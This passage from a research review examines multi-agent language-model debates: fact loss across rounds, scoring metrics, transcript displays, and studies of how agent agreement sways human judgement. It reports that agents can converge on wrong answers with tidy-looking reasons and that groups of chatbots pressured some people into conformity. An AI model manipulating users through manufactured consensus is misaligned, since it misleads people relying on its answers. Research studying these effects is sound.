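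In the structured debate, agents may change their answer only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or another agent offers better grounds. In one example, a patient has a fasting blood sugar of 140 mg/dL on two occasions. In ordinary debate, the agents write that the clinical picture supports the drug metformin and that they agree with each other. In the structured debate, one agent writes that two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm diabetes, and the other cites the guideline that makes metformin the first treatment, so a reader can look up both statements.

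This format raised the combined score compared with ordinary debate, with effect sizes of 1.43 on MedQA and 1.62 on MedThink for Qwen, and 1.99 on MedThink for Llama. It needed about 9% more text but no extra model calls.

Some of this gain arises because an agent that has to take a stance on another's claim usually repeats it, which makes the two texts more alike. Removing the labels shrank the effect by only 6–10%, but it left the repeated claims in place. In a separate check, GPT-4o rated how well the reasons given by pairs of agents fitted together, and gave structured debates 4.86 out of 5 and ordinary ones 4.50. Ratings by three medically trained people correlated only weakly with the measure (0.26), partly because nearly all the pairs they saw were well aligned.

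More closely matched reasons didn't make the answers more accurate. Structured debate scored 2.4 points below a vote without debate on both sets of questions with Qwen and 6 points below with Llama, though these differences could be due to chance. The format makes a debate easier to inspect, but agents can still agree on a false reason.

### Facts that disappear during the discussion

In the medical experiment, ordinary debate also lost some of the main reasoning steps that medical experts had listed behind each MedThink answer. Agents that answered independently covered 88.8% of these steps, compared with 80.2% after ordinary debate and 85.6% after structured debate.

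Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, followed such losses round by round on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. Their procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-5 breaks the background to a yes-or-no question into at most 15 short facts. It marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone judges the question.
2. Each agent receives some of the facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. It writes an opening post that is supposed to mention all its facts.
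3. For three rounds, each agent reads others' latest posts and rewrites its own view in one paragraph. The prompt asks it to keep the facts it knows as far as possible.
4. After each round, a model checks which of the original facts appear in at least one of the latest posts.

The table gives the share of critical facts that remained when every agent read all the others.

| Critical facts remaining (%) | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
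| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1, news | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3, dilemmas | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3, news | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, dilemmas | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, news | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

The loss reached about 72% for GPT-4.1 on news stories when each agent read only one to three others. Repeated rewriting explains some of this loss. GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news when they rewrote their posts without reading anyone else's, compared with 67.8% when they discussed them. Wan and colleagues also score each agent on the facts it started with, but that score falls when an agent picks up facts from others, so the score overstates the loss.

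The facts that remained in the agents' final posts tended to be the more general ones. Even if each was true, together they could mislead by leaving out the conditions needed to understand them. GPT-5 judged that the facts in any final post gave a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of dilemmas and 58.4% of news stories. When it considered only the facts that every agent still mentioned, the figures were 97.2% and 89.8%.

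Lost facts can affect decisions. Wan and colleagues had agents discuss less controversial dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly when given the full background. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of cases. The single model might also have misjudged some of these on a second attempt, so lost facts may not explain all the errors.

The agents also lost viewpoints as the discussion went on, starting with assigned answers on both sides and moving toward the same one. In 59–76% of cases, the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, while guessing between yes and no would match about half the time. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers more varied but barely changed how many facts remained.

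Mixing GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 preserved 59.8% of the critical facts on news stories, compared with 35.7% for a mix of three GPT models. But teams that each used only one of the first three models preserved 56% on average, so mixing them may have added little.

GPT-5's labels for which facts are critical are uncertain. Human annotators accepted about 77% of them and agreed only moderately with one another. Even a good summary has to leave something out, and each agent had only a paragraph.

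A person who reads the whole transcript can see facts that the agents lost. The opening posts contained nearly all the critical facts, but the agents' later prompts contained only the latest posts, so once every agent left out a fact, it was gone from the discussion. Someone who reads only the last round, or a summary of it, misses the same facts.

### Scoring how the agents debated

If the final agreement reveals so little, software might use the rest of the transcript to judge how the agents reached it. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) score a debate on four qualities. In each round, every agent gives a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and another model rates the quality of the agent's reasons, q, from 0 to 1.

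- Engagement is high when agents change their positions and give good reasons for doing so. If x(i, t) is agent i's position in round t, it is the average of q(i, t) × |x(i, t) − x(i, t−1)| over all agents and all rounds after the first.
- Responsiveness is high when agents move toward the rest of the group, again with good reasons.
- Influence asymmetry is high when most changes go toward one agent's position. If p(i) is agent i's share of all the influence, it equals 1 + Σ p(i) log p(i)/log n for n agents. It is 0 when influence is equal and 1 when one agent has all of it.
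- Balance is high when agreement builds gradually. It is low when the agents converge in a single jump or keep moving apart and together again.

For questions with fixed answers, an agent gains influence each time another agent switches to the answer the first agent held in the previous round. In the concert debate that ends on 40, B switches to A's answer, and then C switches to the answer A and B share. This gives A two thirds of the influence and B one third, for an asymmetry of 0.42 if all the changes come with equally good reasons. In the debate that ends on the wrong answer, 38, A switches to the answer held by B and C, and influence is slightly more equal, with an asymmetry of 0.37.

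The responsiveness measure can also count a wrong change and miss a correct one. An agent counts as responsive if it changes its answer and more of the other agents hold the new answer than the old one. A's incorrect switch to 38 counts because both other agents hold 38. B's correct switch from 38 to 40 doesn't, because one other agent holds each answer at that point. Only the quality rating could distinguish the two switches, and it comes from another language model.

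Pitre and colleagues tested the measures on simulated debates about city planning and politics. People read pairs of transcripts and chose the better discussion in each pair. The average of the four measures matched their choice 70–75% of the time, compared with 51–57% for whether the agents reached consensus and 56–63% for a model acting as judge. However, people were told to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which favoured the measures.

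On 100 exam questions, the average of the measures also correlated with a correct final answer at 0.52–0.57, compared with 0.17–0.20 for consensus. When most agents started with a wrong answer, agents reached the right one in 74% of debates with high scores and 40% of those with low scores. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a debate can't easily recover unless agents change their answers, which also raises the engagement score. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Qwen model, all now old.

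### What a flawed transcript is still good for

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, often called hidden states. Some experimental systems let agents send these to one another instead of words, which can save computation but leaves no debate for people to read. At most, another model could translate the numbers into words, and readers would have to trust the translation.

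A written argument can be worth checking even if it had no part in changing an agent's answer. In the concert debate that ends on 38, the text doesn't show whether A adopted that answer because of the arithmetic, the majority or chance, but anyone can still check 38 against the question and see that it is wrong.

Structured debates make such errors easier to find. Wang and Yang examined the 50 correct answers with the least aligned reasons in each set of questions. In ordinary debates, agents relied on contradictory facts in two of these cases on MedQA and one on MedThink, compared with 12 and 15 in structured debates. They attribute the increase to contradictions that vague text would have hidden. In one case about severe blood loss, two agents wrote that blood vessel resistance falls, when it actually rises, then corrected themselves and chose the right treatment.

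Transcripts can also reveal a fault in the system as a whole. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which five agents took turns discussing a school essay and the last agent scored it from 1 to 6. All five had the rubric, the official description of what each score requires. The system's score exactly matched the human experts' on 20 of 72 essays (27.78%).

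Two researchers read every message and marked the kinds of argument in it, such as a proposal, a challenge or a justification, then mapped which kinds occurred in the same debates. Agents tended to justify their points from the rubric and agree in debates that produced the right score, while in those that produced a wrong score they more often proposed scores and challenged one another without referring to the rubric.

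Khatri and colleagues rewrote the prompts to correct this. One agent now had to name a criterion from the rubric before judging whether the essay met it, and two agents could no longer propose new scores. On the same essays, the number of exact scores rose to 29, or 40.28%. The improvement is uncertain, because seventeen scores went from wrong to right but eight went from right to wrong. It was statistically significant in a test for improvement alone, but would have narrowly missed significance in a test for change in either direction. They also tested the new prompts on the essays that had revealed the fault, and didn't compare the system with a single agent.

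After the prompts changed, the number of messages that justified a score from the rubric rose from 52 to 225. A reader could have used such references as a rough guide to which scores to trust before the change, but afterwards the debates behind the 43 wrong scores looked almost the same as those behind the 29 right ones. Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that the new prompts may simply have made every debate sound well grounded.

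## What it takes to follow a debate, and what helps

A transcript helps only people who can follow it. Even the short concert debate runs to nine messages, three from each agent, and a reader has to track three answers while checking the arithmetic behind them. To follow such a debate, a reader needs to be able to say which answer each agent currently holds, notice when an answer changes, give the agent's stated reason for the change, and spot an error in the argument.

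### How to test each ability

Both versions of the concert debate open with A giving the correct answer, 40, and B and C giving 38. A researcher could ask these questions of someone who has just read one of them:

| Ability | Question | Debate that ends on 40 | Debate that ends on 38 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saying who holds what | Which answer did each agent give in round 2? | A and B gave 40, C gave 38 | All three gave 38 |
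| Noticing changes | Which agents changed their answer, and in which round? | B in round 2, C in round 3 | A in round 2 |
| Giving the stated reason | Why did the first agent to change say it was changing? | Adding 20% to 38 gives 45.6, not 48 | The percentage must apply to the reported figure |
| Spotting an error | Is the final answer right? If not, where does the argument go wrong? | It is right | It is wrong, because taking 20% off 48 does not undo adding 20% to the true number |

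The wording of the questions affects how well they test whether a reader followed the debate. Once all three agents agree, anyone can say which answer each one holds, so the first question has to ask about a round in which they might still differ. A reader also has an even chance of guessing correctly whether any agent changed its answer. The reader is much less likely to guess which agents changed and in which round, because three agents with two chances each to change make 64 possible patterns.

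The right answer to the third question is the reason given in the transcript, even if something else caused the agent to change its position. A reader who replies that A gave in to the majority may well be right about the cause, but hasn't reported what A wrote.

People can answer the last question without following the debate, by checking the final answer against the problem. Researchers would therefore need a comparison group that sees only the problem and the final answer. They would also need to use both debates, because otherwise people who always report an error would get full marks.

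A reader could report every answer, change and reason in the debate that ends on 38, the wrong answer, and still believe it is right. If the question is too hard for the reader to check, they may not be able to find the error. But a reader who notices that A dropped 40 even though no other agent had found a fault in A's solution has a reason to look further.

Following a debate is also different from trusting it, enjoying it or finding it persuasive. A reader of the debate that ends on 38 might accept the answer and find the discussion clear and pleasant without noticing that A had earlier answered 40. Researchers often measure trust and satisfaction because they need only a rating scale, but people can give high ratings to something they understand poorly. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reviews earlier work in which explanations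 raised people's trust in a model, even when the explanations misrepresented its reasoning. The effect depended more on how the system presented the explanations than on whether they were correct.

### What people take in from conflicting answers

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what people took from several AI answers, presented as separate passages rather than as a debate. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person gave an answer, read one, two or three passages based on ChatGPT's responses from 2023, and then answered three questions. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others named Germany. The questions covered the country, a supporting detail tied to it, and a detail that all the passages shared.

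Average scores were about the same whether or not people's passages agreed, but these averages mix people who read mostly correct passages with people who read mostly wrong ones. After adjusting for this and other differences, Lee and colleagues found that conflict between passages raised scores by 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect was largest on the question about the country (0.24) and absent on the shared detail. One participant wrote that the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

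Conflict between passages raised scores among people who read two but had no significant effect among those who read three. Some people who read three simply counted how many passages supported each answer. One was confident in the wrong answer because Germany had come up in two of the three passages.

A higher score could mean that a person had understood the text better or had recognised a false claim, which are separate abilities in a debate. For example, someone who read a single passage naming Germany and reported it accurately got the question about the country wrong. Participants didn't have to say which passage gave which answer, and the passages never changed, so the experiment didn't test whether people notice changes.

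Conflict among the passages made people less willing to drop their own answer. Among those who disagreed with the passages at the start, 54 of 57 adopted the passages' answer when all the passages they read agreed, compared with 38 of 54 when three passages split two to one. Among the people in this group who started with the correct answer, 18 of 19 gave it up when every passage was wrong, and 11 of 16 did when two of three were wrong. A system that shows only the final round of a debate hides the conflict that made these readers more careful.

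In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers tested whether arguments help people answer difficult multiple-choice questions about a text. Some people also saw arguments for two competing answers, one right and one wrong. Earlier work had found that a single argument for each side did not help, so the researchers added a round of counter-arguments. People were still about as accurate with the arguments as without them.

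A later experiment was more favourable to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judged debates about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges in the two experiments had different information, so the results don't directly conflict.

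Both experiments used judged debates with fixed sides, so the judge could usually tell from the format alone which debater held which answer, and didn't have to track changes of answer. The experiments also scored only the judge's final choice, so a wrong choice could mean either that the judge lost track of the argument or that the judge followed it and found the wrong side more convincing.

### How much of the process people want to see

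Users may prefer to see less of a debate if following it takes effort. In a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Pareek, Govers and Kollerup had people look up information and solve logic problems using five interfaces, each of which showed the work of a group of agents differently. The researchers studied how participants pictured the system, what they took as signs that it was open and trustworthy, and how they weighed the benefits of seeing more against the effort.

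The best level of detail depended on the task, the interface, the person's expertise in the task and how inclined they were to trust AI in general. This is a good reason to let users expand and collapse parts of the discussion. But the study concerned what people wanted and how they interpreted what they saw. That may differ from what they need to follow a debate, because a user who is happy with a short version can't easily tell what it leaves out.

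People also vary in how much of a single model's reasoning they want to see. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), participants used a display that let them review and steer a model's reasoning before it produced its final output. All valued being able to review the reasoning, but some wanted to skip the rest of the process after giving some feedback.

The people who build multi-agent systems don't agree on what users should see either. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built such systems and used them at work. Eight had technical roles, such as software developer, and five had non-technical ones, such as product manager or designer.

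Some participants took transparency to mean telling users what a system can't do. One complained that products usually list what they can do but very rarely what they can't. Others meant access to the system's inner workings, mainly so that developers could find faults. One developer thought it was too early to design that kind of access for ordinary users, and another wanted detailed records for developers and short summaries for everyone else. Another participant wanted both developers and users to be able to trace the agents' messages step by step.

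These proposals would help with different things. A list of limitations might stop someone from relying on a system for the wrong task, but it wouldn't help them follow a particular debate. A step-by-step record would contain every answer and every change, but an ordinary user might find it as hard to read as the raw transcript. The interviews covered one organisation and people who knew their systems unusually well, so they are better evidence of what designers intend than of what readers can follow.

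Even experienced users need help finding errors. In *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and found mismatches between their needs and what existing debugging tools offered. The researchers then designed a tool to help people with different levels of AI expertise find and correct failures when agents work together. Such failures can be easier to recognise than a bad argument, because a broken workflow often produces a visibly broken result, while a debate can end on a wrong answer that looks as tidy as the right one.

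### Displays and their evidence

Researchers have also built displays meant to make discussions among agents easier to understand. Studies of these displays mostly measured things other than the four abilities.

| Display | Participants | What researchers measured | Closest evidence on following |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threaded forum with a mind map | 18 | Changes to a research proposal, kinds of questions asked, self-rated effort | Remarks about how clear the discussion was |
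| Running summary of agreements and open questions | 12 | Ratings of ease and usefulness | Ratings of whether the summary clarified the main points |
| Avatars marking who contributed | 124 | Ratings of explanations, trust and workload | Interviews about whether people noticed several agents |
| Debate among invented characters | 40 | Where people looked and whether their views changed | Attention to each side's arguments |

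#### Threads and maps

A group chat puts all messages in one stream, so a reply may appear far from the message it answers. A threaded forum keeps each reply with the message it answers. In *Perspectra*, Liu, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a forum in which researchers develop a proposal with help from agents that play experts from different fields. Users can choose which experts join a thread, ask an agent to agree or disagree with a message, and start new threads.

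A mind map beside the forum shows how the messages connect. The label on each link shows whether the agent was raising an issue, making a claim, supporting one, rebutting one or asking a question. Pointing at the label brings up the agent's reason. In the concert debate that ends on 40, a rebuttal link could run from B's check to C's answer of 38, which would help a reader find out why C later changed its answer. Users can also open an agent's memory to see how its view developed. The designers added this feature partly so that people could find out why an agent's position had shifted.

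Each of the 18 participants spent about 30 minutes with Perspectra and 30 with an ordinary group chat. They revised their proposals 5.35 times on average with Perspectra and 2.19 times with the chat. GPT-5 rated the proposals before and after each session on a seven-point scale, and clarity scores rose by 0.87 points with Perspectra and 0.39 with the chat. Participants explored alternatives in 12.5% of their messages to the agents with Perspectra and 1.6% with the chat. They rated the two systems as about equally demanding.

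Some remarks suggest that the forum made the discussion easier to follow. One participant found it "easier to understand what everyone is adding to the conversation". Another said that the replies and the map helped them "mentally group what was going on", but that there was a lot to take in before they could do so.

No one in the study was asked to recall which agent had held which view, or to use the memory feature to explain a change. The extra revisions show that people did more with the discussion, but the display may not be the reason. Perspectra's users could also choose their experts, and its agents challenged one another more than the agents in the chat, which did not use the labelled moves. In a pilot, the map became hard to navigate when it was dense, so the designers kept the forum as the main view.

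#### Running summaries

A summary can spare readers from tracking every message. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), a user discusses a topic with two language models while a third moderates. A fourth model stays out of the discussion and updates a panel beside it. The panel lists the topics covered, the points the participants seem to agree on, the open questions, and the main claims with the reasons given for them.

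Twelve people tried the system on topics such as whether students should be allowed to use AI for schoolwork. All found it easy to use, and they found the summary and the list of agreements useful for clarifying the main points. One found the map of claims harder to understand than the rest of the panel. Turkstra and colleagues didn't compare the panel with a plain transcript, and their survey asked only for opinions, so the study can't show whether the summary helped anyone understand more.

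A summary may help with one ability at the expense of another. After round 2 of the concert debate that ends on 38, an accurate panel could list 38 as a point of agreement and show no open questions. The reader would see all three agents' current answer, but not that A had first answered 40. To help people notice changes, the panel would also have to show earlier answers.

The model that writes the summary can also merge two different recommendations and wrongly list them as an agreement. Readers can catch this error only by checking the messages, which the summary gives them a reason to skip.

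#### Showing which agent contributed what

Readers can't tell which agent holds which answer unless they realise there are several agents. In *Who Did What?*, Rapp, Feick and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures could make this clear. They designed ten avatars, each with props that suggest a skill, such as a magnifying glass over an open book for finding facts. In a test with 100 people, six of the ten clearly conveyed the intended skill.

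They then recruited 124 people to solve four office-style tasks with a working multi-agent system. Each person used one of four versions:

- a short note above the response that named the agents involved
- a longer note that also explained what each agent had been used for
- one merged avatar beside the whole response
- a separate avatar beside each agent's own contribution

The 121 usable sets of answers showed no significant differences between the versions in satisfaction with the explanations, trust or mental workload. With only about 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

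Interviews with 20 of the participants suggested a difference that did not show in the ratings. Most of those who saw the short note thought they were dealing with a single agent, and the merged avatar rarely changed that impression. The longer note made some people aware of several agents, but others ignored it, and one couldn't tell whether it was part of the answer. Separate avatars worked best for showing that there were several agents. One person described getting different perspectives to choose from, although another still thought of the system as one entity with "different personalities".

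The separate avatars came with separate messages, while the other versions gave one combined response, so splitting the response may have helped more than the pictures did. Rapp and colleagues also asked only for people's impressions, and their agents divided up the work instead of debating, so there were no changes of position to notice. Still, the interviews suggest that when any system blends a debate into one answer with a short note about who took part, many users may not realise there was a debate.

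#### Where readers look

Eye-tracking can show which parts of a debate people read. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used it to test whether a debate draws people's attention to views they disagree with. GPT-4 played characters from different professions who took turns arguing about questions such as whether humans should colonise space. The researchers compared this with a search engine that placed supporting and opposing passages side by side. Each of the 40 participants explored four topics with each system, and 39 produced usable recordings.

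The researchers calculated how much of a person's attention went to the opposing side. Let F be the time spent looking at one side's arguments, adjusted for their length, and N the number of characters making them. With o for the opposing side and s for the reader's own side,

share for the opposing side = (F_o/N_o) / (F_o/N_o + F_s/N_s)

Suppose a reader spends 60 seconds on three characters who disagree with them and 30 seconds on one who agrees. The reader averages 20 seconds per opponent and 30 on the ally, so the opponents' share, using these averages, is 20/(20+30), or 0.4. The share is below half because each opponent got less time on average than the ally, even though the opponents got more time in total.

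The debates did not draw significantly more attention to opposing arguments than the search engine did. People with a strong general tendency to favour their own views looked less at the other side, but the debates weakened this effect. The debates were less effective at holding people's attention on opposing views when they already knew the topic well. Interviews suggested that these readers became more selective when later rounds contained little good material.

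Following a debate requires attention, but attention doesn't measure understanding. People may look at an argument for a long time because it interests or confuses them. Shi and colleagues suggest that opposing views in the debates may have drawn less attention partly because the conversational format was easier to read. In the concert debate, eye-tracking could show whether a reader went back to A's opening solution after A changed to 38, but not whether the reader understood why that solution was right.

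### The missing test

None of these studies asked people to reconstruct, from a debate that ended in consensus, which agents had changed position, when and why. The nearest work on noticing changes, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, concerns a single chatbot whose behaviour drifts during a long conversation. Its interface uses the model's internal activity to make the drift visible, and the study reports that this brought users' expectations closer to the model's behaviour. The result may not carry over to debates, where people would instead need to notice an agent switching answers after reading two others.

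A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could show different people the same debates, some ending in the right answer and some in a wrong one, as a plain transcript, a running summary, or a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each round. Everyone would answer the four kinds of question, and the researchers would record how long they took. Another version could require agents to give the grounds for their claims, to see whether readers find the reasons more easily.

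The grid should make the first two kinds of question almost trivial to answer, because it shows every answer and every change. It would help with the reasons only if each change linked to the message that explained it. It might even make errors harder to spot, because someone who sees 40, 38 and 38 in the first column may decide that 38 is right because it appears twice, as some readers did with Germany, and never open the solution that leads to 40.

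## How visible agreement changes people's judgement

Someone who reads the concert debate that ends on 38 sees three agents settle on the same wrong answer. The reader might accept 38 because three agents seem less likely to be mistaken than one, or might still prefer 40 but go along with 38 because it feels uncomfortable to disagree with everyone. Treating agreement as evidence is sensible if agreement makes an answer more likely to be right, but discomfort isn't a good reason to yield, because people can feel it even when the group knows nothing.

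Both readers end up with 38, so their answers alone don't show which of these happened. Researchers therefore ask people whether they felt pressure, vary the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same, or make the agreement uninformative and check whether people still follow it. They measure reliance, which means acting on the agents' answer, and overreliance, which means doing so when the answer is wrong. In all the experiments below, the researchers either assigned the agents their positions or collected separate answers, so nobody watched agents reach agreement through a real debate.

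### The same arguments from more agents

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, tested whether arguments are more persuasive when several agents present them instead of one. They had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots, which everyone knew were AI. The researchers wrote a fixed set of arguments, which either one agent presented or several agents took turns presenting. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after.

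When the agents disagreed with people's views, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position on average, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more people rejected their arguments. When the agents agreed with people's views, those views became more extreme by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one. The one-agent result was not clearly different from either of the others.

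People also reported more pressure to agree when they talked with several agents, and some said they wanted to fit in. Since the arguments were the same, this suggests that some people yielded to a group of chatbots much as they might to a group of people.

The evidence is thin, though. Each group had only about 30 people, and when the researchers analysed the two topics separately, only one showed a clear difference. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the others, and Song and colleagues found that younger people were easier to influence, so it is harder to compare three agents with five. Because the topics had no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether the agents made anyone's judgement worse.

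### Three agents in a group chat

A debate unfolds over several rounds, and people may respond to how agreement develops as well as to how many agents agree. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss questions with three agents, all running on GPT-4o. Each person first gave an opinion from −50 to +50 and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and updated both after each of four rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three patterns:

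- In the steady majority, all three agents opposed the person's opening view throughout.
- With a lone dissenter, one agent opposed it and two supported it throughout.
- With gradual switching, the chat began with one opponent and two supporters. One supporter changed sides in round 3 and the other in round 4.

Each person discussed one question of value, such as whether customers must always leave a tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". People changed their opinions little on questions of value, and by similar amounts under all three patterns, but the amount of change on factual statements differed between patterns. The table shows the average opinion change in either direction, calculated from Lee and Lee's published coefficients.

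| Factual statements | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion change, steady majority | 21 | 29 | 35 | 39 |
| Opinion change, lone dissenter | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Opinion change, gradual switching | 11 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Rise in confidence, steady majority | 8 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| Rise in confidence, lone dissenter | 5 | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Rise in confidence, gradual switching | 12 | 18 | 21 | 28 |

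The steady majority changed people's opinions most, but not always toward the majority's view. By the end, people had moved toward the opposing view by a net 16 points with the steady majority, 14 with the lone dissenter and 8 with gradual switching. Chance could explain the differences between these figures. Some of the movement might have happened without any agents, since a person who starts near one end of the scale has more room to move away from that end than toward it.

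In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) grouped people by how their views changed over the rounds. Of the 41 people who faced a steady majority on a factual statement, 10 were closer to the agents' view after every round than they had been at the start, 7 held their own view more strongly after every round, and 24 did some of each. With a lone dissenter, 14 of 43 were closer to the dissenter's view after every round, although two other agents supported their own. At least one change of sides occurred among 46% of people with the steady majority, 37% with gradual switching and 26% with the lone dissenter, though these differences too could be due to chance.

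People mostly said that the agents had changed what they believed (average rating 4.6), rather than that pressure had made them answer differently from what they believed (2.2). Neither rating differed clearly between the patterns. This is consistent with people treating agreement as information on factual questions, but they may also have yielded to pressure without noticing or without wanting to admit it.

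The steady majority had the largest effect on opinions, but participants rated it less trustworthy and less useful than the group with a lone dissenter. They may have preferred that group partly because two of its agents agreed with them, but this can't be the whole reason, because they rated the dissenter only slightly lower than the other two. Some participants found the steady majority repetitive or suspicious. One wrote, "It looked coordinated or scripted; why is no one raising a counterpoint?" Another wrote that all the agents had agreed with what they already thought, although all three had instructions to argue against it. That person may have changed their opinion and forgotten the original one, or the agents may not have followed their instructions.

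### Watching agreement spread

By the end of the discussion of factual statements, people's confidence had risen 14 points more if they saw agents change sides one by one than if they saw a lone dissenter. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the agents add nothing new.

Their data support this less well than it seems. The two groups saw the same arrangement of agents in the first two rounds, yet the gap in confidence was already 11 points after round 2, before any agent had switched. From round 2 to round 4, confidence rose by about 10 points with gradual switching and about 7 with each of the other patterns. The switching may therefore have added only about three points.

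People's comments are better evidence that seeing agents switch sides affected some of them. One person began to suspect they had missed something after more agents sided with the dissenter. Another said that the argument "finally clicked" as more agents adopted the dissenter's data. Others found the changes confusing, and one went along publicly without being fully convinced. When agents switched without giving a reason, some people suspected that the agents were just following the others or that someone had orchestrated the discussion, and became more resistant.

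Their suspicion was correct, since the researchers had replaced the switching agents' instructions. In a real debate, it is harder to tell why an agent switched. In the concert debate, which ends on 40, B changes first and C follows a round later. The viewer can't tell from C's change whether C checked the arithmetic, which would make the change further evidence for 40, or copied the other two, which would add no evidence.

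### Panels that agree and panels that split

Changing someone's opinion is only a problem if it makes them less accurate, so experiments on overreliance need questions with known answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people 50 cases each. Depending on their group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction.

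These advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases using a series of tests, such as whether the person is over 40. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o only turned each tree's main reasons into readable text. The trees never debated, so their agreement came from separate calculations, though they were all trained on the same kind of data.

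People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. The number of advisers made no clear difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were never clearly better than one. Even with three advisers, the typical person on the dating task did slightly worse than the 70% they would have scored by copying a single adviser every time.

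People were much more likely to follow the advisers when all of them agreed. The table covers cases in which a person's first prediction differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel.

| Three advisers (%) | All agree | Two against one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted a right answer, income | 90 | 46 |
| Adopted a right answer, reoffending | 54 | 31 |
| Adopted a right answer, dating | 59 | 37 |
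| Kept a right answer, income | 21 | 60 |
| Kept a right answer, reoffending | 42 | 75 |
| Kept a right answer, dating | 32 | 65 |

On the income task, people gave up four out of five of their correct answers when a unanimous panel was wrong, but they also accepted nearly all of its corrections when it was right. When people initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 57% of the time if it was unanimous and 51% if it was split. The difference was similar on the other two tasks but could be due to chance. Unanimity led people to rely too much on the panel in some cases but didn't make them less accurate overall, because unanimous advice was more likely to be right.

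With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less willing to switch to the majority's answer when judging reoffending and dating. On reoffending, they switched 67% of the time when all five advisers agreed, 38% when four did and 21% when three did. On dating, the figures were 65%, 42% and 28%. On income, one dissenter made no clear difference, but two reduced switching. It is unclear whether one dissenter helped people recognise bad advice. With one dissenter, people didn't keep significantly more of their right answers, and on reoffending they also rejected more good advice.

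When the panel split three to two, the advice no longer improved people's accuracy. On a scale of 0 to 6, their confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on the income task and from 3.5 to 3.1 on the reoffending task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too much conflicting information. Another reason may be that a split panel's advice contained little useful information. The researchers didn't choose at random which cases would divide the advisers, so the split cases may have been harder.

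People in this experiment reported little social pressure, with averages between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 at every panel size. Some said they gave in, including one who "had to go along" when the advisers formed a majority. Others treated the majority as information. The researchers also checked whether people who felt more pressure, or who rated the AI as more intelligent, followed the advice more often. Only three of the 18 correlations were statistically significant, so they are weak evidence of how common each motive was.

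In a further test, the researchers gave three advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone. People followed them no more often, and their accuracy did not change. If people had relied on the advisers mainly because of social pressure, making the advisers seem more human might have increased that reliance.

### When agreement carries no information

Decision trees that agree are more likely to be right, so following them can be sensible. To test whether people follow agreement even when it is uninformative, researchers have to make agreement unrelated to accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced.

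OpenAI's GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from written details such as mileage, and once from both to give an overall verdict. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the two separate assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate assessments agreed.

| Participants' responses (%) | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
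| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed a right verdict, assessments agree | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Rejected a wrong verdict, assessments agree | 37.5 | 25.0 |
| Followed a right verdict, assessments conflict | 68.8 | 69.4 |
| Rejected a wrong verdict, assessments conflict | 46.2 | 46.7 |

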